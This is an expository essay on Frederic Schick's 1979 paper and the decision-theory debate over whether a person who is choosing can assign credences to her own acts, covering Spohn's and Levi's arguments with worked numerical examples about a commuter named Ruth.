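# Frederic Schick's "Self-Knowledge, Uncertainty, and Choice" (1979) and the case against assigning probabilities to one's own acts

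## Can you predict a choice you are still making?

Decision theory is the formal study of rational choice. It works out which act is best for a person from how likely she thinks various events are and how much she would like each of them to happen. Philosophers disagree about whether these events can include her own acts while she is still choosing among them. Many hold that she cannot foresee what she will decide while she is making up her mind. Some go further and deny that she can even have an opinion about how likely each decision is. The best-known defenders of this stronger view are Wolfgang Spohn, who published his version in 1977, and Isaac Levi, who argued for it from 1989 on. Frederic Schick's *Self-Knowledge, Uncertainty, and Choice* (1979, reprinted 1988), another contribution to the debate, is about when a person can choose at all and when she can see any point in choosing.

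Suppose Ruth goes to work by bicycle or by bus. This morning it is raining lightly, and she has not decided which to take. She knows that she has cycled on about seven in ten mornings like this one. A neighbour who knew her habits would put the chance that she cycles today at 70%. Can Ruth assign the same probability while she is still deciding?

There would be something odd about predicting a choice you are still making. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend who has come into some money. You ask him what he will do with it, and he says he will probably gamble it away at the track. He agrees that saving it would be better, but explains that he is only predicting, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. His evidence may be excellent, but he still seems to be speculating about something that is his to decide. This objection to his attitude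 does not show that his estimate is wrong, or that he cannot really hold it.

Predicting and deciding differ, even when they leave a person expecting the same thing. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) points out that a player who predicts she will lose a match and a player who decides to throw it both end up thinking they will lose. It is harder to say whether someone can predict and decide on the same act at the same time, and making progress on that question requires a way to assign numbers to beliefs.

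### Credences, options and bets

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An option is an act that a person is now choosing whether to perform. Ruth's options are cycling and taking the bus. If, while choosing, she has a credence of 0.7 that she will cycle, that is an act credence.

To compare her options, Ruth needs credences about what each would lead to. Suppose arriving on time has a value of 10 for her, arriving late 0, and getting wet on the bicycle −2. Her credence that she will be on time is 0.9 if she cycles and 0.6 if she takes the bus. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by her credence that the option will lead to it. This is 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 for the bicycle and 0.6 × 10 = 6 for the bus, so she should cycle, and she can work this out without using her 70%.

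Credences are hard to observe, so decision theorists often infer them from bets. Wlodek Rabinowicz gives the standard construction in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). Suppose a bet pays 200 if it rains all afternoon and nothing otherwise, and Ruth would as readily buy it as sell it at a price of 90. Her betting rate is the price divided by the prize, 90/200 = 0.45, and this approach takes that rate to be her credence that it will rain all afternoon. At that price she expects to break even. If she buys the bet, she has a 0.45 chance of gaining 110 and a 0.55 chance of losing 90, so her expected gain and expected loss are both 49.5.

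The construction relies on idealised assumptions. The highest price Ruth would pay for a bet must equal the lowest at which she would sell it, and the ratio of price to prize must stay the same for larger and smaller bets. The offer must also not change her opinion of the weather, though it might if she suspected that the bookmaker had seen a better forecast. A bet on whether she will cycle has a similar problem, because the chance to win 200 by cycling gives her a reason to cycle. Spohn and Levi based arguments on that fact.

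### Two theses

Levi's slogan for the whole outlook is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz separates two claims in it:

- **Weak thesis:** someone who is choosing does not give any of her options a probability of one or zero.
- **Strong thesis:** someone who is choosing does not give her options any probabilities at all.

The strong thesis entails the weak, since anyone who has no act credences has no extreme ones, but the weak thesis does not entail the strong. Ruth's credence of 0.7 that she will cycle satisfies the weak thesis because it is neither one nor zero, yet it violates the strong thesis because it is an act credence. Showing that Ruth cannot be certain of cycling therefore does not show that she cannot think it 70% likely.

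The weak thesis comes in several versions. Some writers deny that a person who is choosing can know what she will choose, while others deny that she can believe it or be certain of it. These versions differ because a person can be certain of something false. If Ruth is sure that she will cycle and then takes the bus, she was certain but did not know, and only the version that denies knowledge allows for her case.

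In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi made two further corrections to Rabinowicz's wording of the weak thesis. He called it false as it stands, though only for the trivial reason that a person who is choosing can be certain that she will take exactly one of her options, and so give that claim probability one. He also objected that the wording overlooks the difference between probability one and absolute certainty. If someone tosses a fair coin for ever, the share of heads settles at one half with probability one, but it is still possible that it never settles. Similarly, an agent with infinitely many equally probable options would have to give each one probability zero, but could do so without ruling any of them out. On Levi's version, the agent must treat every option as a serious possibility, whatever its probability. This makes little difference for Ruth, who has only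 two ways of getting to work.

How much the strong thesis takes away is easy to underestimate. It leaves conditional probabilities alone: Ruth may still have a credence of 0.9 that she will be on time if she cycles. But it extends to every event whose probability depends on which option she takes, as Rabinowicz notes with references to both Spohn and Levi. Write A for cycling and E for arriving on time. The probability calculus then gives

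P(A) = [P(E) − P(E given not-A)] / [P(E given A) − P(E given not-A)].

Suppose Ruth thinks it 81% likely that she will be on time. Then P(A) = (0.81 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.7, so she has an act credence. To avoid having one, she must give up any definite credence that she will arrive on time, though her neighbour can keep one.

Most defenders apply either thesis only to the choice at hand. On Sunday evening Ruth may have a credence of 0.7 that she will cycle on Monday. At half past seven on Monday she still remembers her evidence and nothing has discredited it, so a defender of the strong thesis has to explain what happened to the credence. One answer that Rabinowicz considers is that she keeps it as an observer of herself but excludes it when she chooses. She can switch between observing and choosing, but cannot see the same act both ways at once. This is more plausible than the claim that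 she loses the credence altogether. Rabinowicz also reports the philosopher Howard Sobel's remark that if someone interrupted our deliberation to ask what we were going to do, we would find that we already had an opinion, though this only partly supports the answer.

### Positions before 1979

The British economist G. L. S. Shackle came to the subject through his interest in time. Schick opens his discussion with a 1966 passage in which Shackle imagined history as a book already written, whose pages fate merely turns, and held that in such a world we cannot choose what we do. Earl and Littleboy (2014) quote his later remark that "if the world is determinist, then it seems idle to speak of choice". For Shackle, a real decision brings something new into the world. In a 1961 passage reproduced in *The Kaleidic Economics of G.L.S. Shackle*, he says that no one can predict what follows such a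 decision from what was the case before it, however complete their knowledge. Rabinowicz lists Shackle among the proponents of the weak thesis, but this claim is far broader because, if true, it leaves the neighbour no better placed to predict than Ruth.

Carl Ginet, in "Can the Will Be Caused?" (1962), and David Pears, in "Predicting and Deciding", one of the British Academy's *Philosophical Lectures* (1964), argued from what it is to decide. Andrew Oldenquist's encyclopedia article "Self-Prediction" (1967) attributes the following argument to both of them and to Stuart Hampshire. If a person knows, or thinks she knows, what she will try to do tomorrow, then either she has already decided or she believes that what she will try to do is not up to her. In both cases she has nothing left to decide. So if she still has a decision to make, she does not know what she will decide.

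The argument draws much of its considerable force from the claim that there are only two cases. By his own account, the friend with the windfall is a third. He has not decided, he does not deny that the matter is up to him, and he has good evidence of what he will do. Oldenquist lists several ways to explain such a person away. Perhaps he has in fact decided, at least tentatively, and is only waiting to reaffirm the decision, or perhaps he mistakes a likelihood for knowledge. The last explanation may well fit the friend, who said only "probably". But it concedes that he has a likelihood, so it does not support the strong thesis.

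Oldenquist also questions what the undecided person is supposed to be ignorant of. When Ruth decides to cycle, she does not learn that she will cycle, since she may falter, change her mind or die first. He suggests that she gains only the decision itself and no fact about the future. If so, it is wrong to think that before deciding she lacked information that the decision would supply.

Rabinowicz also counts Alvin Goldman and Richard Jeffrey as holders of the weak thesis. He cites a chapter of Goldman's *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and Jeffrey's *A note on the kinematics of preference* (1977), which appeared in the same journal issue as Spohn's paper. Jeffrey's original theory required act credences. It ranks an act A by the probabilities of its consequences given A, and it defines the probability of B given A as P(B and A) / P(A). If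 P(A) is zero, the ratio is undefined, so an agent who was certain of one option could not evaluate the others. Any probability strictly between zero and one avoids this problem. Jeffrey's original theory could therefore use the weak thesis but was incompatible with the strong one.

### What is settled, and who could know it

Three questions are easy to confuse in this literature: whether earlier events already settle Ruth's choice, whether someone else could predict it, and whether she could predict it herself.

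Prediction by others need not threaten choice. Kant, as Rabinowicz quotes him, held that with deep enough insight into a man's character and circumstances we could predict his conduct as surely as an eclipse, and could still call him free. The problem arises when the person learns of the prediction. Goldman's *Actions, predictions, and books of life* (1968) discusses an imagined book that records in advance what a person will do. In the version told in Broadview Press' *Free Will* (2011), a contrary man named Fred Schmidlap looks up which socks he will wear and puts on a different pair. Any book Fred consults about his socks will be wrong, but a psychologist can predict his choice correctly every time if she keeps her forecasts to herself.

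Ruth cannot keep a forecast from herself. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) starts from a similar rebel, Bob, who acts against whatever a prediction machine shows him, and then supposes that Bob is himself the machine. Few people are as perverse as Bob, but Oldenquist sets out an argument that needs no perversity:

1. Ruth knows all the past circumstances, C, and all the relevant causal laws, and she predicts that C will lead her to cycle.
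2. Her prediction is itself a new circumstance, and it might put her off cycling. She must therefore check that C together with the prediction does not lead to the bus.
3. The result of that check is one more circumstance that might influence her, so she must check again, and so on without end.

Someone predicting her own choice can never include the final prediction in the data she derived it from. Astronomers avoid this regress because their thoughts about a supernova don't affect the star. Oldenquist adds that the effect is not unique to humans, since one could build a simple machine that does x when fed a card predicting y, and y when fed a card predicting x.

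The regress shows only that Ruth cannot prove beforehand, from a complete list of causes, that predicting her choice will not lead her to act otherwise. She can still predict that she will cycle, feel no urge to defy the prediction, and turn out to be right. Oldenquist explicitly sets aside predictions from partial evidence, which yield only a likelihood, and Ruth's 70% is such a prediction.

Ginet reasoned that if decisions had causes, a person could in principle learn those causes and know her decision in advance. Since she cannot know it in advance, he concluded that decisions have no causes. The regress undercuts his first premise, because it gives a reason why a person could not work out her own decision even if it had causes. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller make a related point about the universe in a commentary on the philosopher Jenann Ismael. They say it is a mistake to think that deterministic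 laws would let someone inside the world gather the facts and calculate the rest, even if an observer outside space and time could.

A person who deliberates may still have to *believe* that nothing has settled her choice. Tomis Kapitan's *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (1986) attributes this view to Richard Taylor and to a 1966 paper by Ginet. Kapitan objects that convinced determinists deliberate like everyone else. In his example, a hiker at a fork in the path says that he can take either branch, that he cannot yet tell which he will take, and that he is not aware of anything that will cause him to take one of them. None of this commits him to thinking that no such cause exists. Kapitan calls an event contingent relative to a set of conditions if neither the event nor its absence follows from them. The hiker's choice may be contingent relative to everything he knows,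 even if it is not contingent relative to everything that has happened.

But his ignorance is unusual, because he could end it by making up his mind. Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, calls uncertainty epistemic when it comes from lack of knowledge, and agentive when it comes from the agent not fully using her power to decide. The two can be hard to tell apart when it is unclear whether she controls what she will do later. If Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance she will take the bus, she may not have finished deciding, or she may suspect that at the front door she will give in and take the bus because of the rain, whatever she decides now.

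## What Schick argued in 1979

Schick's paper deals with three problems about choice that Shackle had raised, and introduces each with Shackle's own statement of it. Shackle held that getting around these problems requires radical steps, but Schick disagreed. He wrote that the older problems had "outstayed their time", while the others were elusive and could be troubling.

### A history already written

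The first problem comes from Shackle's picture of history as a finished book, in which, he thought, nobody could choose what they do. Philosophers have argued about this since antiquity, so it is presumably one of the problems Schick wanted retired.

One way to dismiss it, in a reconstruction rather than Schick's own wording, is to separate two claims. If an accurate book states that Ruth will cycle on Monday, then she will. It does not follow that she would have cycled whatever she chose, because if she had chosen the bus, an accurate book would have stated that instead. The entry might even read "Ruth looks at the rain, compares the bicycle with the bus, and chooses the bicycle," which is true only if she chose.

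Shackle supposes something stronger, that everything *must* happen as it does. If he means that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, Ruth's choice can still be one of the events through which the past leads to her cycling. If he means that she had no alternative in any sense, the reply has to show that someone can choose without being able to do otherwise, which is much harder. But neither reading implies that Ruth knows what is written about her in the book.

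### Choosing and self-knowledge

Ruth may be able to work out Monday's entry without seeing the book. She knows what her options are and which of them she prefers, and she knows that she generally does what she prefers. The economist Arnis Vilks (1999), in *A Logic for Changing Beliefs*, credits Schick's paper and a 1991 paper by Levi with discussing the problem this creates, and puts it into formal logic. The following reconstruction adapts his version to Ruth:

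1. Ruth believes that she will take either the bicycle or the bus and not both, and that she prefers the bicycle.
2. Both acts are options for her, and an act is an option only if she does not believe that she won't take it.
3. She believes that she regards both acts as possible.
4. She believes that she is rational: if she prefers cycling and regards both acts as possible, she will cycle.
5. She believes everything that follows from her beliefs.
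6. Therefore, by 1, 3, 4 and 5, she believes that she will cycle and will not take the bus.
7. This contradicts premise 2, so premises 1 to 5 cannot all be true of her.

Vilks writes K for "the agent believes that". If a₁ is cycling and a₂ is taking the bus, premise 2 is ¬K¬a₁ and ¬K¬a₂. Step 6 is K¬a₂, which contradicts the second part of premise 2.

Premise 1 becomes true only when Ruth has worked out that the bicycle is worth 7 to her and the bus 6. Until then she doesn't know which she prefers, and the argument allows her to regard both as possible. The contradiction therefore arises only after she has finished the comparison. She may not have decided even then, because people sometimes see clearly what they prefer and still hesitate.

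Premise 2 is more controversial. Someone offered ten pounds to betray a friend may be certain that she will refuse, yet we would still say that she could have accepted. Rabinowicz, citing the philosopher Erik Carlson, suggests a weaker condition, on which an act stops being an option only if the agent believes that she would not do it even if she deliberated about it. An act can then remain an option for someone who expects not to do it only because she expects not to think about it. This does not help Ruth, because she reached step 6 by thinking about the bus and finding it worse. To avoid the conclusion by rejecting premise 2, she would have to say that an act can remain an option even when she is sure, after full consideration, that she won't do it.

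In the standard logic that Vilks starts from, premise 3 follows from negative introspection, the principle that anyone who does not believe something also believes that she does not believe it. People do not always know their own minds this well, but Vilks shows that the difficulty remains in a weaker logic without that principle, provided the agent believes that both acts are possible for her. Most people who are making a choice would believe this.

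Giving up premise 4 requires only that Ruth have no settled view, while choosing, about whether she will choose rationally. She need not think that she is irrational. Schick's later work on games suggests that he favoured this solution, because he argued there that players can reason well without believing that they are rational. But Ruth may have excellent evidence that she will choose rationally. If she has done what she preferred on hundreds of mornings, a defender of this solution has to explain why she cannot rely on that record today.

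Vilks's own solution is to delay premise 3. He gives the agent a sequence of beliefs, K₀ before she has reflected and K₁ after. At each time she believes everything that follows from her beliefs at that time, but she notices only at the next step what she does and does not believe. At time 0 Ruth can therefore regard both acts as possible without believing that she regards them that way, and without that belief she cannot reach step 6. At time 1 she has noticed that she regarded both as possible, so she concludes she will not take the bus, and remembers that she previously thought she might. There is no contradiction, because premise 2 now describes only her initial beliefs.

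The delay is realistic, but the logic has no symbol for deciding, so it leaves open whether Ruth has decided by time 1. If she has, she foresees her act only because she has made up her mind, and anyone who thinks that choosing excludes foresight can accept that. If she has not, she foresees a choice she has still to make, and the weak thesis (that someone who is choosing cannot be certain which option she will take) is false.

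### Knowledge, belief, certainty or probability

Rabinowicz lists the 1979 paper among works that hold some version of the weak thesis, but does not specify whether Schick denies knowledge, belief or certainty. How well the argument works depends on which of these he denies.

The argument is strongest against certainty. If Ruth is certain of the contents of premises 1, 3 and 4, and reasons correctly, she must be certain that she will cycle. A parallel argument works for knowledge, since she can come to know a conclusion by deducing it from things she knows. But ruling out only knowledge would be a weak result, because she could still be certain that she will cycle as long as she turned out to be wrong.

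The argument excludes belief only if belief is close to full belief, which leaves no room for doubt. Suppose instead that Ruth counts as believing anything she considers at least 90% likely. She is 95% confident of each of three things: that she faces this choice with this preference, that she regards both acts as possible, and that she is rational. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 15%, so she must consider it at least 85% likely that she will cycle. That is below 90%, so she can believe all three without believing that she will cycle. Premise 5 fails for this kind of belief because small doubts add up when she combines several beliefs.

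The same calculation shows that the argument does not rule out act probabilities. Given her confidence in her own rationality, Ruth must have a credence of at least 0.85 that she will cycle, though she can still regard the bus as possible. The argument therefore gives her an act credence, so it can't support the strong thesis that someone who is choosing has, or should have, no act credences.

### Options must be efficacious

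In 2007, Levi cited the paper for the condition "Optionality presupposes efficaciousness", which means that an act is an option only if choosing it would bring it about. As Levi states it, the agent must fully believe that she will carry out the act if she chooses it.

An example from Marion Ledwig's chapter in van der Hoek's *Uncertainty, Rationality, and Agency* (2006) illustrates the condition, though she uses it for another purpose. She could not run 100 metres in seven seconds however hard she tried, so doing that is not an option for her, even in a race where it would be the best thing to do. Arriving on time is not an option for Ruth either, since she could choose the bus and then sit in traffic.

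The condition also deals with Oldenquist's worry that Ruth might decide to cycle and then falter or change her mind. If she takes that possibility seriously, she can choose to set off on the bicycle, but cycling all the way to work is not one of her options. Suppose she is sure that she will set off if and only if she chooses to. Then any uncertainty about whether she will set off is uncertainty about her own decision, and if she thinks it 70% likely that she will choose to set off, she must think it 70% likely that she will set off.

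Efficacy alone does not make self-prediction impossible. Ruth can be sure that choosing the bus would put her on the bus, and just as sure that she won't choose it. Premise 2 therefore also needs the condition that an option is something the agent has not ruled out, which Levi accepts too. Levi relies on efficacy mainly when defending his betting argument, where Rabinowicz had allowed the agent to doubt whether she would perform the act she had bet on.

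### Uncertainty and the 1988 anthology

The paper's title suggests that its remaining problem concerns uncertainty. Schick says at the outset that he will ask when we can "see any point in choosing", and a person with no idea what her acts will lead to might well see none. Shackle had dealt with uncertainty by moving away from probability. Levi credits Shackle with pioneering a formalism for degrees of belief that are not used to calculate expected values. Shackle's approach may be one of the radical steps that Schick thought unnecessary.

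This reconstruction shows how someone could resist Shackle here without giving up expected utility. Suppose Ruth can say only that her chance of being on time by bus is between 0.4 and 0.65. The bus is then worth between 4 and 6.5 to her, and the bicycle, at 7, is better throughout the range. She has a good reason to cycle even without an exact probability for the bus. If the range went up to 0.8, the bus might be worth as much as 8, and she would need another rule or more information to decide. So vague probabilities sometimes leave the choice open, but they do not generally make choosing pointless.

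The paper's placement in a well-known anthology also suggests that it concerns uncertainty. Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1988) reprinted it in *Decision, probability, and utility*, in a part on unreliable probabilities, between Daniel Ellsberg's "Risk, ambiguity, and the Savage axioms" and Levi's "On indeterminate probabilities". In their introduction to that part, *Unreliable probabilities*, the editors question whether a single probability distribution can represent a person's beliefs. They compare drawing a ball from an urn, where we know the random process more or less completely, with a bus strike in Verona next month, about which we know very little. Someone who gives both events the same probability may still reasonably act differently in the two cases, because one estimate rests on much less knowledge.

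This does not fit the self-knowledge argument very well. Ruth's estimate that she will cycle rests on a long record of similar mornings, so it is more like the urn example than the strike example. If she cannot use the estimate while choosing, poor information is not the reason.

Gärdenfors and Sahlin did not put Schick's paper in their next part, on causal decision theory, which ranks acts by the outcomes one expects them to bring about. That part consists of papers by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, by David Lewis, and by Rabinowicz. The placement suggests that they did not see Schick's paper mainly as a contribution to that debate, but he may still discuss Newcomb's problem, the puzzle about predicted choices that divides causal decision theorists from their opponents.

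### Game theory without belief in one's own rationality

Schick returned to the subject in "Surprise, Self-Knowledge, and Commonality" (2000), which he describes in the preface to *Ambiguity and Logic* (2003) as an earlier version of that book's fifth essay. According to Rabinowicz, Schick wanted to show that decision theory and game theory need no dramatic changes even if people cannot predict their own choices.

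Game theory seems to need such predictions because it often assumes common knowledge of rationality. This means that all the players are rational, they all know this, they all know that they all know it, and so on. Each player then knows that she is rational. If she can also work out which moves are rational, she knows that she will not make any of the others, so those moves are not options for her. This is the same problem that premises 1 to 5 raise.

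Players act on what they believe, whether or not it is true, so knowledge can be replaced with belief. Common belief in rationality still includes each player's belief in her own rationality, however, so Schick replaced it with what he called reciprocal belief. Each player believes that the *other* players are rational, that each of them believes the same about the players besides himself, and so on. Rabinowicz prefers a slightly stronger assumption, mutual belief, on which each player also has beliefs about what she herself believes about the others. The two are equivalent if people always believe that they have the beliefs they have.

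A small example shows why a player does not need beliefs about her own rationality. Ruth and her colleague Tom each choose between the café and the library without being able to talk. Tom prefers the library wherever Ruth goes, and Ruth wants to be where Tom is. She believes that Tom is rational, so she expects him to be in the library, which makes it the best choice for her. She can reach this conclusion without assuming that she will go there. If Tom's preference depended on where Ruth went, he would need beliefs about her rationality, and perhaps about her beliefs about his, but he still would not need to predict his own choice.

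The replacement has to be belief rather than knowledge. If Ruth knows that Tom knows she is rational, then she is rational, and she can work this out. If she only believes that Tom believes it, she can leave open whether he is right.

Vilks found a different gap in the usual reasoning. In his four-move version of the centipede game, two players take turns either to end the game or to pass, and each would rather end it now than let the other end it on the next turn. The second player would end the game at the last move, so the first would end it at the move before. Repeating this reasoning, known as backward induction, we conclude that the first player ends the game at once. In Vilks's logic, this does not follow even from three levels of shared belief about the game and the players' rationality, because the first player may doubt whether the second has drawn even an elementary conclusion.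 Vilks recovers the result in a simplified case where both players start with the same beliefs and reason in exactly the same way. So believing that the others are rational may not be enough, unless one also believes that they have followed the argument to its end.

### Choices one expects to face later

On Schick's later view, the limit on self-prediction covers the choices a person expects to face in future as well as the one she is making now. According to Rabinowicz, Schick's reason is that we can already "agonize" about a future act, so it is already an option for us. This claim is much broader than the one about present choices, and Rabinowicz objects that it leads to serious problems in games with several moves.

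He describes a game in which player X moves first. If X goes down, the game ends and both players get 9. If X goes up, Y moves next. If Y goes down, both get 0, and if Y goes up, X makes a final move. Going down then gives both players 0, and going up gives both 10. X should go up, Y should go up, and X should go up again. But X can see that her first move is worthwhile only if she expects to go up at the end. If she can't predict that, she may prefer the safe 9.

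The objection is decisive against a ban on all predictions of later choices, but weaker against a ban on certainty about them. Suppose X takes Y's move for granted and has a credence of 0.95 that she herself will go up at the end. Going up now is then worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 to her, which is more than the safe payoff of 9. The same holds for any credence above 0.9. Y needs certainty even less, since any chance that X will go up is better than a sure 0. X could therefore still make the right first move here if the weak thesis were extended to later choices, though if the safe payoff were 9.99, she would need a credence above 0.999.

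Relying on self-prediction has its own problems in long games. Bacharach points out in *Backward induction and beliefs about oneself* that backward induction depends on what an agent believes she will later believe, what she believes she will later believe she will still later believe, and so on. People's beliefs do not go that deep. He concludes that even in some one-person problems, the standard solution cannot be shown to be rational in the usual sense. This casts doubt on long chains of self-prediction, but X's game requires only one short step.

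We predict our later choices all the time. Spohn's own example is the belief that one probably won't wear shorts next winter. He tried to interpret this as the belief that one probably won't be in a situation where wearing shorts would be best. Ledwig replies that these are different beliefs. In her seven-second sprint example, she can be sure that she won't run that fast while thinking it quite likely that she will be in a race where it would be best to do so. She reports that by 1999 Spohn allowed people to assign probabilities to their later choices. Levi holds that a person can regard her own later choices as she regards other people's.

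Schick's view still captures something that a purely predictive attitude misses. Suppose you could visit a relative and say nothing hurtful, but you expect you would say something hurtful if you went. Staying away may be sensible, but *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* describes the worry that in reasoning this way, you treat your own future choices as mere features of your situation and in some sense deny responsibility for them. This is a reason not to rely on such predictions too easily. It does not show that you cannot make them, and people who never made them would manage their lives badly.

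Schick's extension is also hard to reconcile with the efficacy condition, for which Levi cites Schick's earlier paper. On Sunday evening Ruth can agonize about whether to cycle on Monday. If deciding on Sunday would settle the matter, she can choose then to cycle on Monday, and the original limit already covers that choice. If she suspects that she will give in to the rain whatever she decides on Sunday, then choosing to cycle would not bring it about, and by the efficacy condition cycling is not yet an option. She then has at least as much reason as her neighbour to predict what she will do.

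## From no certainty to no probability: Spohn and Levi

Two years before Schick's paper, Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, rejected act credences of any size. He compared four mathematical versions of decision theory and tested them against a principle he thought almost everyone accepted: an adequate decision model must not contain, explicitly or implicitly, any probabilities for the acts it evaluates. He exempted only trivial conditional probabilities, such as the probability of 1 that Ruth cycles given that she cycles.

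Jeffrey's theory fails this test. A model by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn passes because it assigns a separate set of probabilities to the results of each act and none to the acts themselves. Ruth used this kind of model when she compared a 0.9 chance of being on time by bicycle with a 0.6 chance by bus.

What counts as an act depends on the model. Spohn's example is going from one place to another. Something might get in the way, but a simple model can leave out obstacles and treat the whole journey as an act under the person's complete control. A model that included each step could not treat the journey this way, because the person might then have a probability of arriving that depended on how the steps went.

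The principle also needs a time limit. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, argues that it is better understood as covering acts that a person can perform now, and that extend into the future, but not acts that she will be able to perform only later.

### Probabilities that do no work

The simpler of Spohn's two reasons for the principle is that act credences play no part in choosing. Ruth compared the bicycle with the bus without using her 70%, and a different figure would not have changed the result. So nobody could work out her act credences from her choices or preferences, and Spohn thinks a decision model should contain only attitudes that can be inferred from these. Spohn (2007) restates the point in ordinary language in *The Core of Free Will*, saying that asking how likely you are to do something is no part of deliberating about whether to do it.

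*Prediction and Decision* helps to explain why. Evidence that an outcome is likely bears on the question of what you will do, while considerations in favour of an act bear on what to do. Ruth has cycled on seven mornings in ten, which is good evidence that she will cycle today but not a reason for her to do so.

This is a persuasive account of how Ruth should rank her options, but it does not follow that she has no act credences. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek quotes a parallel from Edward Elliott. In Leonard Savage's standard decision theory, how much a person would like an event outside her control makes no difference to her choice, but she may still prefer some of these events to others. Ruth can hope that her team wins tonight even though that hope makes no difference to how she gets to work.

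Rabinowicz asks why Ruth should discard a credence that does no harm. He also thinks it could help. If an option, such as a taxi, looks unattractive and she already thinks she is very unlikely to take it, she can reasonably spend less time considering it. The credence then affects how she deliberates, even though it adds nothing to the value of the taxi.

### Betting on your own act

Spohn's other reason is that bets do not measure act credences, because a person's willingness to bet on her own act depends only on how much she would gain. Rabinowicz supplies numbers, which fit a morning when heavier rain makes cycling worth 4 less to Ruth than taking the bus. A bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she cycles. She would gain 5 from the bet and lose only 4 by cycling, so she should take the bet and cycle. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 would gain her only 2, so she should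 refuse it and take the bus.

Both bets have a price-to-prize ratio of 2/3. If Ruth's willingness to bet reflected a credence that she will cycle, she would treat them alike, buying both if the credence was above 2/3 and neither if it was below. No credence explains why she buys one and refuses the other.

Ledwig, in *The Rationality of Probabilities for Actions in Decision Theory*, replies that the price matters too. In an example from Spohn's 1978 book, he would watch a film for 30 marks but not for 5, whatever he had to pay if he missed it. Ledwig would refuse both offers if she stood to lose 10,000 marks, since something might always stop her from watching. Spohn can answer that his model assumes complete control. She objects that he never justifies this assumption, which is acceptable only if it leaves out nothing relevant, and that people trying to lose weight often lack such control.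 She concludes that the principle should be dropped, but her examples seem only to limit it to acts that a person does control, such as setting off on a bicycle.

Rabinowicz's more serious objection holds even if Ruth has complete control. She may be sure that she would cycle if she decided to, yet doubt that she would decide to after buying the bet. To remove this doubt, she would have to be certain that she will choose rationally, and then, as in the argument about self-knowledge, she would be certain what she will choose. So on this reading, Spohn's argument for the strong thesis requires him to deny the weak thesis, which the strong thesis entails.

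A repaired version avoids the problem. In heavy rain, Ruth at first thinks she probably won't cycle. When the bookmaker offers her a gain of 5, she thinks she will probably take the bet and cycle, so the offer has changed the credence it was supposed to measure.

This seems to prove too much, because a large enough bet on something she might do next year would also make her more likely to do it. Rabinowicz considers distinguishing the two cases by imagining that Ruth forgets the bet as soon as she makes it, so that it cannot influence what she does next year. This would not work when she chooses the bet and the act together, because she would have no time to forget.

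Rabinowicz accepts that people have no betting rates for the options they are choosing between. He concludes that credences need not correspond to betting rates, which is more plausible than that people have no credences about their own acts. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying. The bet would lower his confidence, but that does not show that he had none before.

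Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that could in principle reveal an act credence. Ruth agrees to take whichever side of a bet on her cycling the other party chooses, with no idea which side that will be. The bet pays 10 if she cycles, and her credence that she will is 0.7. At a price of 7, she expects to break even on either side. At a price of 6, she expects to gain 1 by buying and lose 1 by selling. If she judges the agreement by the worse of the two expectations, she will accept only at a price of 7, which is the prize multiplied by her credence. The agreement gives her no reason to cycle, because she does not know which side she will have. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever completely ignorant in this way, so the method has little practical use.

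### Levi's derivation

Levi treats the journey and the bet as a single choice. Return to the lighter rain, when the bicycle is worth 7 to Ruth and the bus 6, and suppose she can buy a bet that pays 10 if she cycles. She now has four options:

| Option | Value if the bet costs 8 | Value if the bet costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle and bet | 9 | 7 |
| Cycle without betting | 7 | 7 |
| Take the bus and bet | −2 | −4 |
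| Take the bus without betting | 6 | 6 |

His argument then runs as follows:

1. At any price up to 10, cycling with the bet is at least as good as every other option. Above 10, Ruth does better not to bet. The most she would pay is therefore the full prize.
2. Her betting rate for cycling is 10/10 = 1.
3. If her betting rate is her credence, she is certain that she will cycle. Levi takes this to be absolute certainty, because the price is exactly 10 and not slightly less.
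4. By the weak thesis, an act is an option only if the agent regards it as a serious possibility. Ruth no longer regards the bus as one, so it is not an option.
5. The same reasoning removes every act that is worse than the best, which leaves only admissible options, the ones that the principles of rational choice permit.
6. Those principles therefore never rule out anything that a person could choose.

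Levi finds this conclusion unacceptable, because principles of choice are supposed to rule out options at least sometimes. He had argued in *Rationality, prediction, and autonomous choice* (1989) that principles a person uses to criticise her own choices cannot also serve as laws for predicting them. To criticise her choices by the rule of maximising expected utility, Ruth must be able to consider an option that the rule forbids. Levi therefore keeps the weak thesis and concludes that she should have no act credences, not even a vague one that puts her chance of cycling between 0.6 and 0.8.

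Rabinowicz objected that if the bicycle and the bus were equally good, the same reasoning would give each a probability of 1. Levi answered that Ruth would pay the full prize for a bet that she will take one of the best options, but that a tie does not determine what she would pay for a bet on either option alone.

The weak thesis is a premise of this argument. Without it, Ruth could be certain that she will cycle and still count the bus as an option, one that the rule forbids. This is one sense in which Schick's position prepares the way for Levi's, but only if Schick denied certainty and not just knowledge, because otherwise step 4 would fail.

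The history is different. Levi credits Spohn and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, not Schick, with pushing him to disallow act credences.

### Can Ruth consider the bet by itself?

Rabinowicz denies that step 1 reveals a betting rate. Ruth is willing to both cycle and pay 10 for the bet, but it does not follow that she would pay 10 for the bet by itself. If she had the slightest doubt that she would cycle, she would be risking 10 with no chance of a gain. He compares her to a motorist behind a slow vehicle who is willing to change lanes and accelerate. If the motorist is not sure he will change lanes, he should not be willing to accelerate.

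Levi replies that Ruth cannot have this doubt. Cycling with the bet is one of her options, and the efficacy condition requires her to be sure that she would carry out any option she chose. She also cannot consider the bet by itself while she is choosing how to travel. If the journey were not up to her, she could consider the bet by itself and assign the journey a probability, but she would not be deliberating about the journey.

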